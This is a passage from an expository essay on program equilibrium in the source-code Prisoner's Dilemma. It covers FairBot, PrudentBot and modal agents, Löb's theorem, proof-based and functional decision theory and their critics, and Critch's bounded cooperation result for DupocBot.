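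2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This combines the two statements in line 1, with "∧" meaning "and".
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

Since PA proves both statements, each program finds the proof it needs, and Bill and Rose get 2 each, whereas two CliqueBots written in different languages would have got nothing.

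The programs do not need the same axioms to cooperate. According to Barasz and colleagues, it is enough that both programs' formal systems can prove everything that some common system proves, and that the common system can carry out this kind of argument.

### Why FairBot's safety depends on soundness

A program X is unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. FairBot meets this definition because it cooperates with Y only if there is a proof in PA that Y cooperates with FairBot, and if what PA proves is true, Y does cooperate.

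The last step assumes that PA is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. Safety from betrayal requires this soundness, and consistency alone is not enough. Two FairBots cooperate whether or not PA is sound, because they do so as soon as the proofs exist.

To see why, suppose that Bill's FairBot uses PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but by Gödel's theorem, adding it to PA doesn't produce a contradiction. Rose submits a program that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. PA has no such proof, so her program defects. But Bill's system proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and therefore that Rose's program cooperates, so his FairBot hands over the blue cap and gets nothing in return.

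PA is a safe choice because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules derive only true statements from true ones. In practice it would be easier to mislead FairBot about its opponent's code. If Rose shows Bill one program and runs another, a sound proof about the program she showed him does not protect him. Barasz and colleagues list the perfectly reliable exchange of source code among the most artificial features of their model.

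If two unexploitable programs cooperate with each other, they form an equilibrium. A player can get 3 only by defecting against a program that cooperates, which is impossible if that program is unexploitable. The most she can get against it is 2, which she already gets when both programs cooperate, so she can't gain by switching to another program.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates with an opponent only if it passes two checks:

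- **Cooperation check:** PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot check:** PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The DefectBot check is meant to screen out opponents that would cooperate with anyone.

The DefectBot check needs PA+1 because of opponents such as FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that PA has no such proof. PA cannot do this, because an inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that PA fails to prove any particular statement would show that PA is consistent. PA+1 can do it because it adds the axiom that PA is consistent. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can therefore prove that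 FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects.

If both checks used only PA, FairBot and PrudentBot itself would fail the DefectBot check, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and against copies of itself. Using a system stronger than PA+1 for this check is safe and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs.

We can now work out how PrudentBot plays against each of the following programs:

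- **DefectBot** fails the cooperation check, since it never cooperates. Both programs defect.
- **CooperateBot** passes the cooperation check but fails the DefectBot check, since it cooperates with DefectBot too. PrudentBot defects and gets 3, while CooperateBot loses 1.
- **FairBot** passes the DefectBot check, and PA can verify this. What remains is that PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot does. This is the same circle as in line 1 of the proof for Bill and Rose, so both cooperate.
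- **PrudentBot** also passes the DefectBot check, since PA+1 proves that DefectBot fails PrudentBot's cooperation check. Each copy then cooperates if PA proves that the other does, and by Löb's theorem both cooperate.

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

The results for all five programs are below, with the payoff to the program on the left listed first:

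| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

CooperateBot is the only program here that ever loses 1. DefectBot is as safe from betrayal as FairBot, but it never achieves mutual cooperation. CliqueBot achieves it only with copies of itself, and gets 0 against FairBot and PrudentBot because it defects against them. PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot and equally well against every other opponent in the table.

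### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. Informally, a modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent plays, either against the agent itself or against certain simpler modal agents. More exactly, X is a modal agent if there are simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves:

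> X(Z) = C if and only if φ( Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C )

Every reference to the opponent's moves in φ must be inside a □. For FairBot, φ is □*p*, where *p* is "my opponent cooperates with me". For PrudentBot, φ is □*p* ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬*q*), where *q* is "my opponent cooperates with DefectBot", ¬ means "not", and ⊥ is a contradiction. ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent, so the second half of the formula is the DefectBot check in PA+1.

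A modal agent treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they always make the same moves. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its own text but defects against a reworded version that behaves identically.

Restricting agents to provable facts also ensures that their rules determine what they do. Without this restriction, rules such as "do the same as the other player" and "do the opposite" can allow several pairs of moves or none. Logicians had already proved that if a statement *p* is defined by a formula in which *p* occurs only inside □, the definition has a solution, and PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Barasz and colleagues use this result to show that the formulas of two modal agents determine how they play against each other.

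One can find the solution by calculating the agents' moves at a series of levels, numbered from 0. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every lower level. There is nothing below level 0, so everything counts as provable there. The moves eventually stop changing as the levels rise, and the moves on which they settle are the ones the agents actually make. These are the moves of the program named first in each pair:

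| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against FairBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | D |
| 3 and above | D | C | C | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where even false statements count as provable. At level 1 it defects, because DefectBot did not cooperate at level 0. FairBot cooperates with itself at level 0, so it also cooperates with itself at level 1 and every higher level.

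We can use the same method to analyze a contrary program that tries to do the opposite of its opponent, cooperating if and only if PA proves that the opponent defects against it. When it plays FairBot, both cooperate at level 0. At level 1, FairBot still cooperates but the contrary program defects, and from level 2 onwards both defect. The contrary program ends up making the same move as FairBot because PA cannot prove that FairBot's proof search will fail.

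Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a computer program. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns has since formalised modal agents in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third program

PrudentBot's formula refers to a third agent, DefectBot, which is not playing. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot needs some such reference to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. If a modal agent considers only how its opponent plays against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

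Let X be an agent of this kind, with the formula φ(*p*), where *p* is "my opponent cooperates with me". PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X's move against CooperateBot is φ(true). Suppose PA also proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot will find that proof and cooperate, and PA can prove this too, so X's move against FairBot is also φ(true). Since X cooperates with FairBot, it must cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that considers only how its opponent treats it cannot distinguish the two, because both provably cooperate with it.

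This result is specifically about cooperation with FairBot. An agent can defect against CooperateBot and cooperate with its own copies without referring to any third program. For example, it can cooperate if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates but PA does not, and defect otherwise. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable in PA, so this agent defects against it. Against a copy, the agent's calculated move is defection at level 0 and cooperation at every higher level, so the two copies cooperate. But it defects against FairBot, as the theorem requires.

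### Is it good to exploit CooperateBot?

In the table, PrudentBot does better than FairBot only by defecting against a program that would have cooperated with it anyway. Barasz and colleagues raise the objection that it might be a virtue in FairBot to cooperate with those who trust it blindly, but they think this treats programs too much like people.

Barasz and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out, which would spread the virus to your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but you know it almost certainly won't mutate. With suitable payoffs, you and the virus are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the virus is a CooperateBot. Nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not making them sicker. Barasz and colleagues argue that almost anything that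 seems to pursue goals, from viruses to governments, could count as a CooperateBot in some such game. They would treat a virus differently if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, because it might be worth negotiating with.

The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players should be able to exploit bad play. Barasz and colleagues quote the passage, although Binmore also rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Defenders of FDT would defect against CooperateBot too, because its move does not depend on theirs.

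The virus example is persuasive largely because nobody cares what happens to a virus. If Bill submits CooperateBot, PrudentBot keeps its own cap and takes his, leaving him worse off than if he had never played. PrudentBot treats Bill and the virus alike because it checks how an opponent behaves, not whether anyone is harmed. Barasz and colleagues can answer that the payoffs should already include the player's concern for others. Suppose Rose values each unit of Bill's payoff at *w* units of her own. Cooperating with his CooperateBot is then worth 2 + 2*w* to her, and defecting is worth 3 − *w*, so she should cooperate if *w* is above one third. But she would then also prefer to cooperate with DefectBot, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma for her. If *w* is below one third, she still does better by exploiting him, and the game does not settle whether doing so is morally right.

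Exploiting CooperateBot may also protect other cooperators. Duclaux and colleagues point out that DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, meaning that it earns more than they do and so spreads. FairBots don't prevent such a population from forming. In a mixture of FairBots and CooperateBots, everyone gets 2, so CooperateBots can become more common by chance. If their share is *c*, a newly arrived DefectBot averages 3*c*, which is more than 2 once *c* exceeds two thirds. PrudentBots earn more than CooperateBots in any mixture of the two, so they tend to displace them before DefectBot can profit.

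On the other hand, the DefectBot check can make PrudentBot miss an exchange that would have benefited both sides. A more forgiving version of FairBot might cooperate with DefectBot as well as with any program it can prove will cooperate with it. PrudentBot could never exploit this program, but it defects because the program fails the DefectBot check. The forgiving program then finds no proof that PrudentBot will cooperate, so it defects too and both get 0. FairBot in PrudentBot's place would have got 2. Cooperation with DefectBot is meant to indicate that an opponent will cooperate unconditionally, but this program does so only with DefectBot.

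Barasz and colleagues expect such opponents to be rare. They think that most opponents will either ignore predictions, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or respond to them sensibly, like FairBot, and that PrudentBot is good enough against both kinds. They do not claim that it is the best program against every possible opponent.

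## Does proof-based cooperation need functional decision theory?

FairBot and PrudentBot each follow a rule written for the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than comparing payoffs, and they would make the same moves whatever their authors thought about Newcomb's problem. Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work, and they regard a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exchange of source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. But a causal decision theorist can accept all their theorems. Whether she also needs FDT depends on whether she is choosing a program or is already running as one.

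### Choosing a program

Suppose Rose follows CDT and must submit a program on Monday. On Tuesday, her program and Bill's will read each other and play. She is sure that Bill has submitted FairBot. She cannot change his program, but she can affect its move, because it will read hers. Of the five programs in the earlier table, CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot would each get her 2, while DefectBot and CliqueBot would get her 0.

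FairBot is therefore one of her best choices, and it is better than CooperateBot if there is any chance that Bill has submitted DefectBot instead. If that chance is *d*, FairBot averages 2 − 2*d* and CooperateBot averages 2 − 3*d*. DefectBot gets 0 whichever program Bill has submitted, so it ties with FairBot when *d* is 1 and otherwise does worse.

Rose can work this out without thinking about subjunctive dependence. Her program is a commitment in Schelling's sense, since it binds her and Bill's program can read it. CDT recommends making a commitment whenever its effects are worth having, just as it would recommend that the farmer with the early corn sign a contract.

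CDT authors can still fail to cooperate. If Bill and Rose are each certain that the other will submit DefectBot, neither expects to gain anything from FairBot, and both may submit DefectBot. Two FDT authors who knew that they reasoned alike would avoid this, since each would treat the choice of program as settling both submissions, and would compare a payoff of 2 from FairBot with 0 from DefectBot. But a slight doubt that the other will submit DefectBot is enough for a CDT author to prefer FairBot. If each thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other has submitted FairBot, and otherwise expects DefectBot, then FairBot's expected payoff is 0.02 and DefectBot's is 0.

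### When the program is already running

Suppose instead that Rose is the program, a piece of software that makes her own decisions. She has been running for a week, and Bill's FairBot has already read her code. The payoffs and her opponent are the same, but she has no chance to submit a different program.

If she follows CDT, she reasons that FairBot has either found a proof that she cooperates or failed to find one. Defecting gets her 1 more than cooperating in either case, so she defects. FairBot therefore cannot have found a sound proof that she cooperates, so it defects too, and she gets 0. An author who followed CDT would have got 2 against FairBot.

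If Rose follows FDT, she asks what the function that FairBot has been studying should output. If it outputs "defect", she gets 0. If it outputs "cooperate" and FairBot can prove this, she gets 2. So she cooperates, and she does not need to bind herself in advance.

In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares explains what such an agent controls. He imagines a predictor, Omicron, who can work out whether you will take one box but not much else about you. Omicron has no copy of the whole person, but may well have run the part of your reasoning that settles this problem. Soares does not think he personally controls the past, but he thinks his decision procedure controls the future ahead of each of its instances, including the one Omicron looked at. Likewise, the code that FairBot read contains the procedure Rose is now using.

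A causal decision theorist can reply that somebody wrote Rose. According to MacAskill's global CDT, the best program for her author to install was one that cooperates with FairBot, and if he installed something else, he built her badly. If Bill's program had not read her yet, Rose could even fix the mistake herself by rewriting herself as FairBot. Once it has read her, however, she calculates that the change would just lower her payoff by 1. Soares and Fallenstein used retro blackmail to raise the same difficulty.

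Both sides accept these figures, so another theorem about FairBot would not decide between them. A result showing how well an author can do by choosing a program in advance would help. If someone proved that a CDT author, preparing a program for games she could not foresee, would always choose one that moves as an FDT agent does, then FDT would describe good programs that CDT can already recommend. Retro blackmail is compatible with such a result, because it defeats a CDT agent who is already running, but an author who chose before there was any code to steal could have installed a rule of never paying.

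### Deriving cooperation from a decision rule

FDT's defenders hope for an agent that works out when to cooperate by applying a general rule that does not mention cooperation. Slepnev proposed such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He treats the world as a computer program that runs the agent's program and returns the agent's payoff. The agent can read the code of both programs, and neither involves chance.

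This approach is called proof-based updateless decision theory. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein give, the agent starts with the highest possible payoff and works down. At each payoff *u* she takes each possible policy *a* in turn and looks for a proof in PA of this statement:

> If I do *a*, I get at least *u*.

She does the first *a* for which she finds a proof. (Their version has "exactly *u*", which makes no difference in their examples.) If there is no proof for any policy, she uses a default. In the Prisoner's Dilemma she observes nothing before moving, so her only policies are "cooperate" and "defect".

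This rule doesn't need the graph *G* that FDT otherwise requires. Nobody has to tell the agent where her copies are, because a proof about her payoff must account for them. Against an exact copy, PA can prove from the code that she gets 2 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects, so she cooperates. In retro blackmail, the blackmailer's copy of her would refuse if she would, so PA can prove that she loses nothing by refusing, and she refuses.

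Now let her play FairBot. We can calculate the result with the method used earlier for modal agents, in which a statement counts as provable at one level if it is true at every lower level. Suppose that at each payoff she tries "cooperate" before "defect":

| Level | Agent | FairBot | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 2 |
| 1 | D | C | 3 |
| 2 | D | D | 0 |
| 3 | C | D | −1 |
| 4 and above | D | D | 0 |

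At level 3, for example, she cooperates because she got 2 at the only lower level where she cooperated. This is no longer true at level 4, where the best remaining guarantee is that she gets at least 0 by defecting. Both players end up defecting, even if she tries "defect" first.

This happens because FairBot responds to a proof that she cooperates, not to her cooperation itself. To show that cooperating is worth 2, PA would have to prove that if she cooperates, then PA proves that she does. But whether she cooperates depends partly on there being no proof of anything better, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein warn that their rule may fail when other agents are searching for proofs about it. When Rose reasoned by FDT, she assumed that FairBot could prove her move, and PA cannot establish that assumption here.

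Two FairBots overcome this obstacle because their rule tells them to cooperate as soon as they find a proof that the other cooperates. Their designer wrote the preference for that outcome directly into the rule.

### The choice between $5 and $10

A more basic problem for the proof-based agent is that in PA, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose an agent can take and keep either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If she found a proof that she will not take the $10, she could prove both "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

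Let φ be the pair of statements "if I take the $5, I get $5" and "if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose an agent first checks whether PA proves φ, and acts on φ if it does. If PA proves φ, she takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first statement is true. The second is true because she doesn't take the $10. PA can verify all this from her code, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it then proves φ. She finds the proof and takes the $5, even though the $10 was available and every statement she relied on was true.

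An agent who starts from the highest payoff avoids this trap. If PA proved that she would not take some bill, it could also prove that taking the bill leads to a high payoff. But if she then took the bill for this reason, PA would have proved something false. So as long as PA is sound, she never takes a bill for this reason, and she ends up with the $10. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that this rule, when the agent applies it to herself, picks the best policy for which PA can prove an outcome.

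The protection disappears when she applies the rule to somebody else. Suppose there is also a $1 bill, and a program always takes it. PA proves that this program never takes the $5, so it also proves "if the program takes the $5, it gets $10". A search for the program's best choice may therefore return "the $5". Soares and Fallenstein use an equivalent example, and wonder how complicated something has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

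Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the difficulty. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes an agent whose first option pays $1,000 and whose second pays $5. Her source of information gives 99 per cent probability to each of two statements, "if you take the first, you get $1" and "if you take the second, you get $5", so she takes the second. Both statements are then true, so checking the source's record for accuracy would not reveal a problem. She needed to know what the first option would pay, but in standard logic an if-then statement about an option she doesn't take is true whatever payoff it gives.

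### Playing chicken

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a partial repair, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) sets out. They give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a computation will ever finish, and therefore whether a proof exists. Using some formal system S, such as PA, she proceeds as follows:

1. If S proves that she will not do *a*, she does *a*.
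2. Otherwise, for every possible act *a*, she finds a payoff *u* such that S proves "if I do *a*, I get *u*". If she cannot find one for some act, she gives up.
3. She does the act with the highest payoff.

They call the first step playing chicken with the universe. Because of this step, a sound system can never prove that she will not take the $10, since she would respond to such a proof by immediately taking it. S does prove "if I take the $10, I get $10". If it also proved "if I take the $10, I get $0", it could combine the two to prove that she does not take the $10, which is impossible. So S cannot prove the misleading statement, and she takes the $10. The same argument makes her take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with an exact copy.

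No real computer has a halting oracle, though this matters less if the aim is only to define a good decision. A more serious limit is that S has to prove a definite payoff for every act. Commenters on the post call the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial when the programs and their payoffs are identical, expect moderate difficulty when the programs differ, and say they have "no foothold at all" when the payoffs differ.

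The repair also prevents mutual cooperation between the agent and a FairBot that searches for proofs in S. If S proved that the agent cooperates, it would also prove that she does not defect, and her first step would then make her defect. So a sound S contains no proof that she cooperates. FairBot will therefore defect against her, and the most she can get is 0. A FairBot that used a stronger system would not face this barrier, but it would still have to find a proof that she cooperates.

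Giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random instead would mean she never has to suppose something impossible, but Slepnev answers that this works only if her copies' random choices are correlated with hers, which is unrealistic. Suppose she and her copy normally cooperate, but each independently defects by accident once in a million games. When she does, her copy almost certainly cooperates. Judging by these outcomes, she would value defecting at nearly 3 and cooperating at nearly 2, so she would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

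Later work has nevertheless moved towards probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory that maximise expected utility, after Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work on agents that rely on proofs. They ask whether such agents keep their properties over time, not whether they cooperate with FairBot.

So far, the programs with the best guarantees were written by people who already knew which outcome they wanted. Showing that cooperation can come from a decision rule would require a rule that does not mention cooperation, can run on a real computer, and provably gets a payoff of 2 against its copies and against FairBots. The rule should also handle opponents whose payoffs differ from its own.

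### Suppositions that cannot be true

These difficulties also arise outside proof searches. If a decision function outputs "cooperate" on some input, that output is logically necessary, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. Yet an FDT agent must consider what would follow if the function output "defect" instead. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, a paper by Soares and Fallenstein, calls such logically impossible suppositions counterpossibles.

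Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They would like an operator, "true", that revises an agent's probabilities as if some mathematical statement held. It might give, for example, the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would have if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so their formula takes the graph *G* as given. They also consider letting the agent imagine that she used a different decision function. But the predictor modelled the function she does use, so she would have to imagine that this model behaved like the other function, which again requires a logical counterfactual.

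*G* is easy to draw by hand when the opponent is an exact twin of the agent. It is harder when the opponent does the same as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein say that the graph should then make the opponent's move depend on the agent's function and a source of randomness, but that nobody has a general method for constructing such a graph. The task gets harder still if the opponent's program is in another language or contains only a rough model of the agent.

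MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the most natural way to fill the gap gives useless answers. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, either mathematics would be radically different or everything would follow from the contradiction. Because the laws of nature rest on mathematics, he imagines a world with no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. An agent who pictured that world whenever she considered defecting would learn nothing about her twin.

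Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved conjectures, some of which must be contradictory. They add that an FDT agent only has to answer narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a mathematician does not know that the conjecture is false, while an FDT agent may be almost certain what she will do and must still suppose otherwise.

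Demski, replying to MacAskill, agrees that the problem would be a decisive objection to FDT if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. An EDT agent who has proved that she won't do something cannot condition on doing it, because the probability is zero. Demski also argued at first that CDT faces the problem, because physics is ultimately mathematics. Another commenter objected that one can take a mathematical model of a physical system, change its state at some moment, and calculate what happens next. This supposition breaks a physical law but is well defined. Demski then withdrew his argument. Causal decision theorists do disagree about what to suppose when the past and the laws of nature determine one's act, and Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT against a dilemma of this kind. On present evidence, though, the problem is worse for FDT.

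A definition would settle this if it derived the dependencies from a description of the world and the agent, without needing someone who already knows the desired answer to specify them. It would also have to give sensible results in problems nobody had in mind when writing it.

### When two systems compute the same function

Even with such a definition, an FDT agent would need to know which other systems compute her decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign also means "negative" to the foreigners, their calculator works out the sum and then negates the result, so the two run different algorithms. If the foreigners use the sign for positive numbers, the two run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks there are just two physical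 processes, and which algorithm they run depends on how we choose to interpret them. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation of her, so whether FDT recommends one box or two would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

A defender can answer that the dependence still holds in this example. On either reading, someone who sees 7336 on one display can expect −7336 on the other. If an agent's twin prints "D" when he hands over his cap, the agent can still treat his move as tied to hers. But MacAskill expects the same problem to arise for any account of when one process depends on another's algorithm. Most theories of physical computation allow many ways to match the states of a process to the steps of a program. Under one of these mappings, some part of the American economy might happen to match the FDT algorithm. An agent who supposed that her function had a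 different output would then also have to suppose a different economy, and that difference could far outweigh the $1,000 she was deciding about.

Demski accepts that a good theory of computation should not have this consequence. He thinks we need such a theory anyway, for example to say which physical systems can suffer, if suffering depends on what they compute. This argument gives people who share his view of the mind a reason to expect an answer, but it does not provide one.

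MacAskill also objects that FDT must draw a sharp line where there is none. Suppose a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, both inclines people to take one box and puts money in it. FDT recommends taking two boxes, because the correlation is merely statistical. If a person instead inspects the condition and fills the box accordingly, FDT's defenders would presumably recommend one box. There are many cases in between, such as an inspector who barely understands what she is doing. Demski rightly replies that every theory of expected utility has sharp switches, since a tiny change can make the second-best option the best. But in ordinary cases the two options are almost equally good when the advice changes. In MacAskill's cases, a small change in how well the inspector understands her job could shift an option's calculated value by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

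Conditional programs largely avoid this dispute. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, not that its opponent computes the same function, and the rules of the game define cooperation by whether the cap changes hands. A FairBot and a PrudentBot compute different functions and still get 2 each. FDT agents who lack each other's code cannot use this test. Answering MacAskill in their case would require an account of computation that excludes contrived matches, like the one with the economy, for reasons independent of rescuing FDT.

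### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues make part of FDT precise. An ordinary causal graph has a variable for the agent's decision, *D*, and one for her payoff, *U*. They give each variable a partner, called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its direct causes. A graph with these extra variables is a mechanised causal graph. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, *D̃*. CDT intervenes on the decision itself, as in the formula given earlier. Updateless CDT and FDT intervene on the rule instead:

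- Updateless CDT: E( *U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*) ), using a graph of physical causes
- FDT: E( *U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*) ), using a graph that also shows logical dependence

In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule, *D̃*, to the mechanism of the prediction. Changing *D̃* changes the prediction, but changing only the decision, *D*, does not. Updateless CDT and FDT therefore both recommend taking one box.

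In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, what the agent should do depends on what it means to change her decision rule. Suppose that she and her twin have identical source code, which a computer translates into a decision rule for each. One could imagine changing the result of this translation on the agent's machine alone. The shared source code explains why the two rules normally match, but the twin's rule stays as it was, so the agent should defect. One could instead imagine that the same source code had translated differently everywhere. That changes both rules, so she should cooperate. Updateless CDT and FDT use the same formulas and disagree only about which graph to use.

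FairBot's ability to read code makes a difference here. When FairBot reads Rose's present code, a physical arrow runs from her decision rule to its move, so an updateless CDT agent has a causal reason to cooperate. If it reads only an old copy, the arrow starts at the old copy, and she needs a logical arrow to connect that copy with what she does now. Assume that FairBot can prove what each kind of agent will do. Rose then gets these payoffs:

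| | FairBot reads her present code | FairBot reads an old copy |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT agent** | 0 | 0 |
| **Updateless CDT agent** | 2 | 0 |
| **FDT agent** | 2 | 2 |
| **FairBot, installed by a CDT author before any copying** | 2 | 2 |

As in retro blackmail, an agent who is already running needs FDT's logical dependence only if her opponent relies on something her present rule did not cause. An author who acts early enough does as well as an FDT agent in both columns.

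An agent cannot learn from the graphs which logical arrows to draw. For physical causes, MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would answer the question in principle. An experimenter would find many similar agents facing the same problem, assign them decisions or decision rules at random, and record what they get. The experimenter has to intervene from outside, so that a predictor cannot foresee the assignment. Testing a logical arrow this way would require making the same source code translate differently everywhere it exists. MacDermott and colleagues call it FDT's epistemic problem that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could find out what she needs to know.

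## What limited computation allows

FairBot might search for a proof forever, but a real program must eventually stop and act on what it has found. This limit hampers FairBot less than one might expect, and PrudentBot more. Other limits apply even to programs that can search forever.

### No program is best against every opponent

For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. X gets at most 0 from this opponent, while DefectBot gets 3. So no program can get the highest possible payoff against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues observe that a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code.

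Such arbitrary opponents exist even among modal agents, which respond to provable behaviour and ignore how a program is written. If two modal agents ever behave differently against a modal opponent, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot, but FairBot and PrudentBot get 0 because they defect against DefectBot.

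JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot applies the same test, so the two make the same move against every opponent, but only JustBot can be exploited. If an opponent cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, JustBot finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates while the opponent defects, and it loses 1. No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way, because modal agents make the same move against JustBot as against FairBot. JustBot would therefore count as being as safe as FairBot under a standard limited to modal opponents.

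WaitFairBot is a family of programs, one for each number K, that are slow to start cooperating. In the level-by-level calculation used earlier for modal agents, WaitFairBot defects at every level up to K. After that, it cooperates as long as its opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. The table gives the moves for K = 1, first against the ordinary FairBot and then against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+2, which is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent:

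| Level | WaitFairBot | Ordinary FairBot | WaitFairBot | FairBot using PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | C | D | C |
| 1 | D | D | D | C |
| 2 | D | D | C | C |
| 3 and above | D | D | C | C |

The ordinary FairBot stops cooperating before WaitFairBot has started, and both get 0. The stronger FairBot keeps cooperating long enough for both to get 2, but it also fails when K is 2. According to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They leave open whether some weaker standard could identify a best modal agent.

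### Proofs of limited length

DupocBot is FairBot with a limit, *k*, on the length of the proofs it considers. It checks every string of up to *k* characters and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects. Its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The limit is in characters rather than lines because even a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store.

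Like FairBot, DupocBot is safe from betrayal at any limit if its proof system is sound. But a low limit can prevent it from cooperating. With *k* = 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short. Two DupocBots with this limit would defect against each other and both get 0.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough. This is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. A proof that one cooperates would apparently have to show that it finds a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on, and it seems that no proof of limited length could contain all that. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them got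 it wrong at first.

Critch's proof uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two DupocBots with limit *k* cooperate". The theorem is roughly this:

> If the system proves □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*, then there is a number *k̂* such that the system proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* greater than *k̂*.

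The condition holds for DupocBots. If there is a proof of at most *k* characters that they cooperate, each of them finds it and cooperates, and the system can verify this from their code for all values of *k* at once. The system therefore proves that they cooperate for every *k* above some threshold.

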